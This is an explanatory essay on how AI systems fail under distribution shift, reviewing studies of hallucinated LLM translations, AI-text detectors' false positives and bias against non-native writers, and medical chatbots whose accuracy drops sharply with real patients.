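General-purpose language models, which train on text from many fields, rarely hallucinate when translating ordinary text into major languages. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Meta's Llama 2, on 500,000 English news sentences. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations and 0.46% of the Chinese ones. Native speakers checked a separate sample of flagged translations and confirmed severe errors in 87% of the German ones and 97% of the Chinese ones. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely. Further training on pairs of hallucinated and corrected translations cut the hallucination rate by an average of 96% across five languages.

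Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, searched about 16 million translations by four commercial models and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one in 3,000. Their definition is broader than the earlier one. For two of the models, about two thirds of the cases were translations into the wrong language, which most readers would notice. Others were harder to spot, such as a Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. When 17 models translated the 5,435 source texts, each hallucinated on between 33% and 84% of them. These rates are so high because every text had already caused a hallucination.

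Neither study compared familiar fields with unfamiliar ones. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues came closer in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Specialists scored each translation by starting at 100 and subtracting penalty points per 100 words, with penalties ranging from 1 for a minor error to 25 for a critical one. The models averaged 95.2 on a theoretical treatise that already had two English translations and 79.9 on a book of drug recipes that had none.

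Two of the ten recipe passages, both dense with rare terms, accounted for nearly all of the difference. The other eight scored within four points of the treatise, which implies that the two averaged about 35 or less. The models could translate most of the recipes well without a published version to copy. Passages with rarer terms scored lower (r = −0.97), although two extreme passages can account for much of such a correlation. A reader can count rare terms before requesting a translation, and so can at least partly foresee this kind of failure. The specialists did not count hallucinations separately from other errors.

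Rare languages cause similar trouble. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored text translated through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of widely used languages but 75.4 on sequences of African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored 43.7. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic information in 36 languages. GPT-5.4 mini produced enough output for the researchers to count all 36 as supported, but no system met their standard for usable translation into or out of Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating from English into languages like Dinka. Bansal and colleagues take scores that low as a sign of hallucination when the system is a language model.

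In major languages, small additions may be the harder problem. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work for a commercial translation provider, describe a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" that never named the country. The Dutch translation added "North Korea's". The guess is plausible, probably because many texts about such programmes concern North Korea. Vasileva and Sim report that the company's quality-checking models missed some additions of this kind. A detector can't flag every added word, because human translators sometimes add words to make a text clearer.

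None of these studies repeats the 2019 experiment on a current model, so there is no direct measure of how much hallucination outside familiar fields has declined.

### How readers react to clumsy and misleading translations

Tang and colleagues write that hallucinations "can severely undermine user's trust and safety", but they did not measure trust. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, had already tried to measure it in a pilot study with 89 people in the United States. Each participant read five machine translations of news, presented as the output of one system. They rated their trust in the system, answered a question about the text, read a human translation, and then rated their trust again.

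In Martindale and Carpuat's study, everyone saw the same good translations except the fourth. This was another good translation for the 29 people in the control group, a clumsy one that roughly kept the meaning for 32 people, and a fluent but misleading one for 28. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered fully after one more good one. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading translation, which was not significantly different from the control group's change. The researchers had predicted that the misleading translation would damage trust more. Trust in the misleading translation itself was 3.00 before people saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards.

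There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers did not check whether people noticed that the human translation contradicted the misleading one, so some may never have realised they had been misled. Second, half of the people who had understood all the good translations answered the clumsy translation's comprehension question wrongly, so they had good reason to mark the system down.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, dealt with both problems in a study of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. To help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item, participants read four of her messages with English translations, chose which of two photos matched each message, and then learned whether they were right. The second and third translations contained errors, and the type of error depended on the participant's group.

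One group saw clumsy errors that did not affect the choice of photo, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Another saw errors that pointed to the wrong photo. In one case, the Spanish speaker wrote that she had stepped on letters, which matched a photo of a decorated floor, but the translation read "Write letters" and suggested a wall of handwritten notes. A third group saw errors that changed the meaning but did not affect the choice.

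Afterwards, participants rated their willingness to use the system again on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.81 for clumsy errors, 2.90 for misleading ones and 3.00 for harmless errors of meaning. The first two did not differ significantly, but both were significantly lower than the third. Participants were therefore about as reluctant to use the system again after clumsy but harmless errors as after errors that led them to the wrong photo, even though they had learned whether their choices were right. The differences are small, and no group saw only correct translations, so the full effect of each kind of error is unknown.

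Misleading errors made participants with little or no Spanish choose less accurately, but their confidence did not fall significantly. Those who knew Spanish well were unaffected. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language often relied on bad translations because they couldn't check them, not because they believed them.

The two studies suggest that a severe but fluent error can reduce trust in a system no more than a clumsy but harmless one, and perhaps less. If so, the move from statistical to neural translation made bad output less common but also harder to recognise. Complete hallucinations may be an exception, because a line about kidney patients would look absurd in film subtitles. Neither study tested errors that obvious, although Martindale and Carpuat suggested doing so. An addition like "North Korea's" fits its surroundings, so it doesn't look wrong to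 the reader.

### The 2017 Facebook mistranslation

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. The officers had relied on an automatic translation and believed he had written "hurt them" and was planning an attack, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017, The Times of Israel).

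Most of the details come from the newspaper Haaretz. According to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man suspected of incitement and then released him. Haaretz reported that the post included a photo of him leaning against a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, the newspaper said that Facebook's translation service had produced "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. It also said that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

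The cause of the error is unclear. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* repeats what Arabic speakers told Haaretz, that the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but resembled the verb "to hurt". Language Log called this description puzzling. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced its switch to neural translation that August, so a neural system plausibly made the error. But these reports do not establish which model translated the post, what its training data contained or how confident it was.

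Distribution shift may have caused the error, for instance if the man used a dialect spelling that was rare in the training data. But if the system confused two similar words, it misread the source, whereas the medical translator ignored it. The case is better evidence about reliance, because the officers acted on a short, fluent translation that gave no sign of being wrong, though anyone who read Arabic could have corrected it.

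## AI-text detectors applied to unfamiliar writers and newer models

Teachers and editors use AI-text detectors to judge whether a language model wrote a text, but they usually have no way to check the answer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector cannot cite evidence as a plagiarism checker can. A detector gives only a label and a score, and a wrong label can lead to an innocent student being accused of cheating.

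### How detectors score a text

Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts by people and texts by language models to tell the two apart. OpenAI built one using pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic, as it explains in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Generators tend to choose likely words, so their text usually surprises another language model less than human writing does. The standard measure is perplexity, which for a text of n words is

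$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where P is the probability the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. If every word had a probability of 1/50, it would be 50. These detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much the surprise varies across a text.

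Either method produces a score s, and the detector flags a text if s reaches a threshold τ. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts it flags:

$$\text{FPR}=P(s\ge\tau\mid\text{human}),\qquad \text{detection rate}=P(s\ge\tau\mid\text{machine})$$

Raising the threshold τ can lower the false-positive rate and the detection rate but cannot raise either. Vendors choose τ by testing the detector on a sample of texts, so the rates they publish hold only for similar texts. Different writers can change the false-positive rate, and a new text generator can change the detection rate.

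Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 1,000 human-written essays, 50 of them by non-native English speakers, and sets the threshold τ so that the detector flags 50 essays in total. The overall false-positive rate is 5%. If 30 of the flagged essays are by non-native speakers, the rate is 60% for them and about 2% for everyone else. At a college where half the students are non-native speakers, the same detector would flag about 31% of human-written essays.

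### Essays by non-native English speakers

In the best-known test of this problem, published in March 2023 as *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and one from OpenAI, on two sets of human essays. One set had 91 practice essays from a Chinese education forum for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The other had 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary and the American essays a simpler one. The table shows the average percentage of essays flagged.

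| Essays | Original version | After the change in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.22 | 11.77 |
| American eighth grade | 5.19 | 56.65 |

The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the rewriting, even though ChatGPT had now helped to write them. This is strong evidence that the detectors were responding to vocabulary rather than to who wrote the essay. The result for the American essays is weaker evidence because ChatGPT had edited those too, so flagging them was no longer clearly wrong. Perplexity rose in the enriched TOEFL essays and fell in the simplified American ones, as the explanation predicts.

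The two sets differ in more than the writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that high scores for non-native writing may reflect subject matter, the conventions of a discipline or personal habits. The rewriting experiment partly addresses this concern because it kept each essay's author and topic the same. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They did not test Turnitin, the detector that most of the university decisions described below concern. Turnitin later reported that its false-positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

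All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, we would expect at most about three such essays, since 0.612⁷ × 91 ≈ 2.9. The detectors therefore tended to make the same mistakes, so a teacher who checked one detector's result with another would have gained less evidence than they might have thought.

Whether a writer is a native speaker has no bearing on whether a machine wrote the essay, so in Arora, Huang and He's terms this ought to be a background shift. The shift caused errors because predictability is a poor guide to authorship, and anyone who writes plainly can produce predictable text. The method already had this weakness, but the change in writers made the resulting errors much more common. The direction of the bias can also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech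 were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. A detector that relied only on predictability would then be more likely to wrongly flag the native speakers' essays.

### Generators missing from the training data

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 generators in eight genres, such as news, recipes and book summaries. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts, then measured how much of the machine text the detector caught. The table gives detection rates in per cent for five detectors and four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

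| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2 text | 96.3 | 72.4 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base, trained on ChatGPT text | 36.7 | 54.2 | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| Binoculars, based on predictability | 68.9 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 91.9 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| Originality | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 89.9 |

The first row is a clear case of distribution shift. With the same detector and threshold, the detection rate fell by more than 60 points when the generator changed from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPTZero detected 97% of GPT-4's text, so the drop can't be explained simply by that text being harder to recognise. GPTZero had trouble detecting GPT-2's text, which suggests that text from an old generator can be as unfamiliar to a detector as text from a new one.

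Changing the genre or the generator's settings had similar effects. RADAR, another trained classifier, caught 99.9% of GPT-4's news articles but only 0.7% of its reviews. One change to how generators choose words from their predicted probabilities lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news text, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 100% to 0.1% when both the generator and its settings changed.

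Other errors in RAID have less to do with distribution shift. ZeroGPT's false-positive rate never fell below 16.9% at any threshold. Choosing the threshold on a better sample could not have fixed this, which suggests that the detector itself is weak.

Classifiers that researchers train themselves still perform unevenly on text from newer generators. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on generators absent from their training data. One missed 23.25% of text from GPT-5.2 but only 0.76% of text from DeepSeek V3.2. The other missed about 3.5% of the text from each.

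### The share of accusations that are false

A false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of accusations are false. That share also depends on how many essays are machine-written. If π is the fraction of machine-written essays, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of accusations that are false}=\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+d\,\pi}$$

Take 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and a detector that catches 90% of those.

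| False-positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 67% |

The detector catches the same 90 essays in both cases, but at the higher rate two in three accusations are against honest students. Even at 1%, the share of false accusations rises if cheating is rare. With 20 machine-written essays instead of 100, there would be 18 correct accusations and about 10 false ones, so about 35% would be false. Teachers rarely know π, so they cannot work out how likely it is that a flagged essay was machine-written.

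A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay. If each honest essay had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a student who wrote 40 would have a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice the risk is uneven, because a detector may repeatedly flag a student whose style resembles machine text and never flag most others.

### Universities that stopped using detectors

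OpenAI released its classifier in January 2023. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of machine-written text and flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, the 1,000 essays above would produce 26 correct accusations and 81 false ones. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". The classifier had performed poorly even in OpenAI's own tests, so distribution shift need not have been the reason. But OpenAI had also warned users about silent failure, saying that on texts very different from the training data, the classifier was "sometimes extremely confident in a wrong prediction".

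Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector the following month. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives several reasons, including the bias against non-native writers and Turnitin's refusal to explain in detail how the tool worked. The university had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so at a 1% false-positive rate the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

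Other universities followed. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* cites cost, bias and unreliability, and reports that in the university's own tests the tool had more than once labelled human writing as 100% machine-generated. The University of Cape Town stopped using detectors in October 2025, according to Nozulela's *UCT drops use of AI detection software* (2025). CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (August 2026) reported that Nanyang Technological University in Singapore would not treat AI probability scores as evidence of misconduct.

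Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Its memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), is unusual in mentioning trust. It describes "growing distress and anger" among students and states that false accusations harm their trust and wellbeing, but it measures neither. It also reports that, from 2023 to 2025, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because instructors had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, since the finding means only that there wasn't enough proof.

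Some instructors objected when their university cancelled Turnitin's AI detection. A faculty post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, says the change came mid-semester without warning and that unauthorised AI use is substantial, especially in online and writing-heavy courses. Many institutions have kept the software. Undark (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of California's community colleges and all but one California State University campus used Turnitin, whose products also include plagiarism checking.

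In at least one case, a student went to court. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, sued after Turnitin gave his history essay an AI score of 100% and the university found him guilty of misconduct (Steptoe, *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*). Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor had also relied on his experience and the essay's content, according to Newsday. In January 2026 a judge ordered the university to clear Newby's record, calling its findings "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (Rutgers Bloustein School, *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student*, 2026). The same administrator had made the original decision and handled the appeal (LCW, *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*), so the ruling was partly about unfair procedure, and it gives no estimate of how often Turnitin is wrong.

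### Better detectors and continuing distrust

Some detectors have become much more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four 2025 models. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors and on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote both from a plain prompt and in imitation of a particular author. The table gives error rates in per cent. For Jabarian and Imas, it shows the lowest and highest rates across genres and, for missed machine text, across models as well.

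| Detector | Human text flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | Machine text missed (Jabarian and Imas) | Human text flagged (Epoch AI) | Plain machine text missed (Epoch AI) | Imitations missed (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8 | 0–2.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4 | 0–7.0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Originality | 0–2.2 | 0–4.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 18 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 31–78 | 0.5–51 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

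The commercial detectors caught nearly all plainly prompted text from recent models, so a new generator need not make detection collapse as it did in RAID. The imitations came from the same models, so their higher miss rates must come from how they were written. It is unclear whether more training on such text would fix this or whether some of it is too close to human writing for any detector to tell apart.

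The low false-positive rates warrant some caution. Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each genre using the same texts they then scored, so their results show each detector at its best. Pangram also did well with thresholds fixed in advance. In Epoch AI's test, which used default settings, Originality flagged 10% of the human fiction, compared with only 0.25% of the novel extracts in the earlier study. The versions, thresholds and texts all differed, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a buyer could not have relied on the earlier figure.

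A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. At Washington State, which ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in one semester, that rate would mean as many as 900 false flags. *Pangram is good* (Wheeler, 2026) found one false positive in 800 texts. Pangram claims a rate of one in 10,000, and a single error is too little evidence to reject that claim.

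Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested student essays or reported separate results for non-native writers, so their figures don't show whether the bias that Liang and colleagues found persists. Neither tested Turnitin. Six months after Jabarian and Imas published their results, Washington State declined in a memo to endorse any AI detector, partly because of student privacy and the spread of tools that disguise machine-written text.

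Nobody appears to have measured trust in detectors before and after they improved, but experiments with other systems suggest that trust can be slow to recover after errors. Some universities have stopped using detectors, while editors have begun using them to screen submissions. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) says the detector is shaking up publishing and leading authors to alter their writing.

In October 2026 a writer accused that year's winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing of using a language model. The dispute prompted a newsletter article, *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026), about what we can infer about a single text from a detector's claimed accuracy. As the base-rate calculation shows, this depends on how common machine writing is among similar texts, and nobody knows how common it is among prize-winning stories.

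False positives often harm people other than the detector's users. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says a prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she said she had written herself. The client may have taken the detectors' agreement as confirmation, although detectors can share errors. McGraw did not press the matter and has since changed the way she writes.

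## Medical chatbots moved from exam questions to real users

A medical chatbot's errors put its users at risk, while an AI-text detector's errors usually harm writers, who did not choose to use it. ChatGPT was receiving more than 40 million healthcare questions a day in early 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Language models score very well on medical licensing exams, but experts write those questions and include the findings needed to answer them. Patients have to describe their own symptoms, and they may not know which ones matter.

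### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best course of action from a five-point scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario suggested.

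Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The table shows the percentage of cases with a right answer.

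| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

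The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient's safety. About 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

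The doctors wrote the scenarios for this study, so the models could not have memorised them. The models still named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full text, so unfamiliar medical content cannot explain the low scores when people used the models. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favoured answers that named more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

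### Where the right answers were lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants. The participants then named one in under 34.5% of cases. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 points between the models' answers alone and their conversations, and by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' answers.

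To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint from The New York Times, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as their location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

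Nine of 30 conversations is 30%, close to the 26 points lost at this stage, so omissions could account for most of that loss. But the sample is small, and the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

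In the best-known example, two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant listed the same symptoms but called the pain "the worst headache ever" and wrote that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this person to seek emergency care.

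Bean and colleagues present this as a case of similar messages getting opposite advice, but the first participant left out the sudden onset, an important sign of this kind of bleed. The first reply was still unsafe, because severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also indicate meningitis, which GPT-4o named in its reply to the second participant. One pair of conversations isn't enough to tell how much the wording mattered, since a chatbot may give different replies to the same message.

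The largest loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At least half of the participants who were offered a relevant condition left it out of their answer, even assuming that everyone who named one got it from the chatbot. The models usually offered wrong suggestions too, mentioning an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants eventually named, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This failure of communication would happen even with a model that made equally good suggestions for familiar and unfamiliar messages.

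### Whether an incomplete message counts as a shift

Users' incomplete messages count as distribution shift under a broad definition, because developers test models on full case descriptions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly criticizes medical benchmarks for starting from an already organized case and skipping the patient's first message. Incomplete messages also occur outside the trial. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, describes missing context and leading questions.

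The objection is that a model can't use a symptom nobody has mentioned, so it would be unfair to call every resulting error a model failure. When a classifier trained on film reviews mislabels a book review, the text contains the evidence for the right label. But a patient's message that doesn't say where the pain is may not contain enough evidence for a diagnosis, and a doctor who had only that message could not make one either.

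But a doctor who received that message could ask for more information. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know what is relevant, and Bean told The New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions too. The case resembles the flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, where none of the usual answers is right. An incomplete message often calls for a follow-up question, which exam questions never do. The user left out the information, but a model that gives a confident diagnosis without asking has still failed under a shift that its developers could easily have foreseen. The published counts from the transcripts don't separate conversations in which the model asked from those in which it didn't, so it is unknown how much of the 26 points the failure to ask explains.

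### Exam scores and simulated patients

MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, was one of two obvious tests for predicting the trial's results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

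The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. They were also too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

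The researchers then checked whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. A perfect match would give a slope of 1 when one score is plotted against the other. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for the course of action and −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error reach about 0.5 either way, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

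This doesn't contradict the finding in question answering that a model's SQuAD score predicted its score on Amazon reviews. That finding came from comparing many models on one new source. Bean and colleagues compared scenarios, and they tested three models, which is too few to show whether a better exam score goes with better results for users.

### Changing the wording without changing the clinical facts

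The two headache messages differed in a clinical fact as well as in wording. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) isolated wording in *The Medium is the Message* by altering patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put the text in capitals or lower case, made the tone more uncertain or more dramatic ("colourful"), and swapped or removed the patient's gender. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, after the researchers excluded conditions specific to one sex.

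They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. From each reply, a program extracted three yes/no recommendations: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or receive a clinical resource such as a test. Models can change their advice when asked the same thing twice, so the researchers subtracted this background rate. If T is the recommendation for an original message i, T′ the one for the altered message and T″ the one for the original sent again, then the effect of the alteration is

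$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T'_i\neq T_i]\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T''_i\neq T_i]$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the two recommendations differ and 0 if they agree. For example, if repeating 100 messages changes the advice in 10 cases and adding typos changes it in 17, the effect of the typos is 7 points.

The table gives results for advice on managing at home, averaged over the models. The last column counts only harmful changes, in which a model switched to telling a patient to manage at home when clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care. Both columns are in percentage points above the background rate.

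| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed wrongly to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |

The results for typos, spaces and lower case are the most persuasive, because these edits leave the words' meaning intact. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages for tone and gender, which could have altered a detail, although the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Some changes in the models' answers after a gender swap may also be reasonable, since many illnesses that affect both sexes are more common in one.

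These alterations are background shifts in Arora, Huang and He's terms. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on the messages did not change, so roughly as many alterations must have corrected bad advice as spoiled good advice. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have seen no problem, but some patients would have received worse advice because of how they typed.

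Each alteration did lower accuracy on a second dataset, by between 5% and 9%. This dataset had 1,333 cases, mostly from licensing exams, and the models had to name the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6% when the model questioned a simulated patient over several turns and 7.5% when it read the full case, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The change of dataset or task more likely explains the fall. Gourabathina told MIT News that models often train on exam questions and then face quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

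### Replacing the right option in exam questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the patient cases unchanged. A clinician reviewed the questions, and they kept the 68 where this was now the right choice. They reasoned that if a model had worked out the answer from the case, its accuracy should stay the same.

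Accuracy fell for all six models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and another reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder in one respect. A model can answer the original by finding the best option, but to answer the altered version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, and exam questions often include options that are partly right. The researchers did not test doctors on the same questions, so we don't know how much of the fall is specific to models. The experiment mainly shows that a high exam score depends partly on having the right answer among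 the options. Patients don't offer a list of options, which is one reason not to expect the same score from a conversation.

### Cases revealed in stages

A third experiment examined how models reason before they have all the facts. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. The models received each case in stages. They first made a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions worth considering, and later chose tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment.

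Models failed the differential-diagnosis questions most often, in many cases more than 80% of the time, and did best on the final diagnosis. *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a Washington Post article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the AIs "got it wrong 80% of the time". This makes the result sound worse than it was, because a model passed a question only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, and so fail 80% of the time. The models' average accuracy over all the stages was between 81% and 90%.

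Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because a list fails whether it has one disease too many or one too few. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and models built for reasoning did better than the others.

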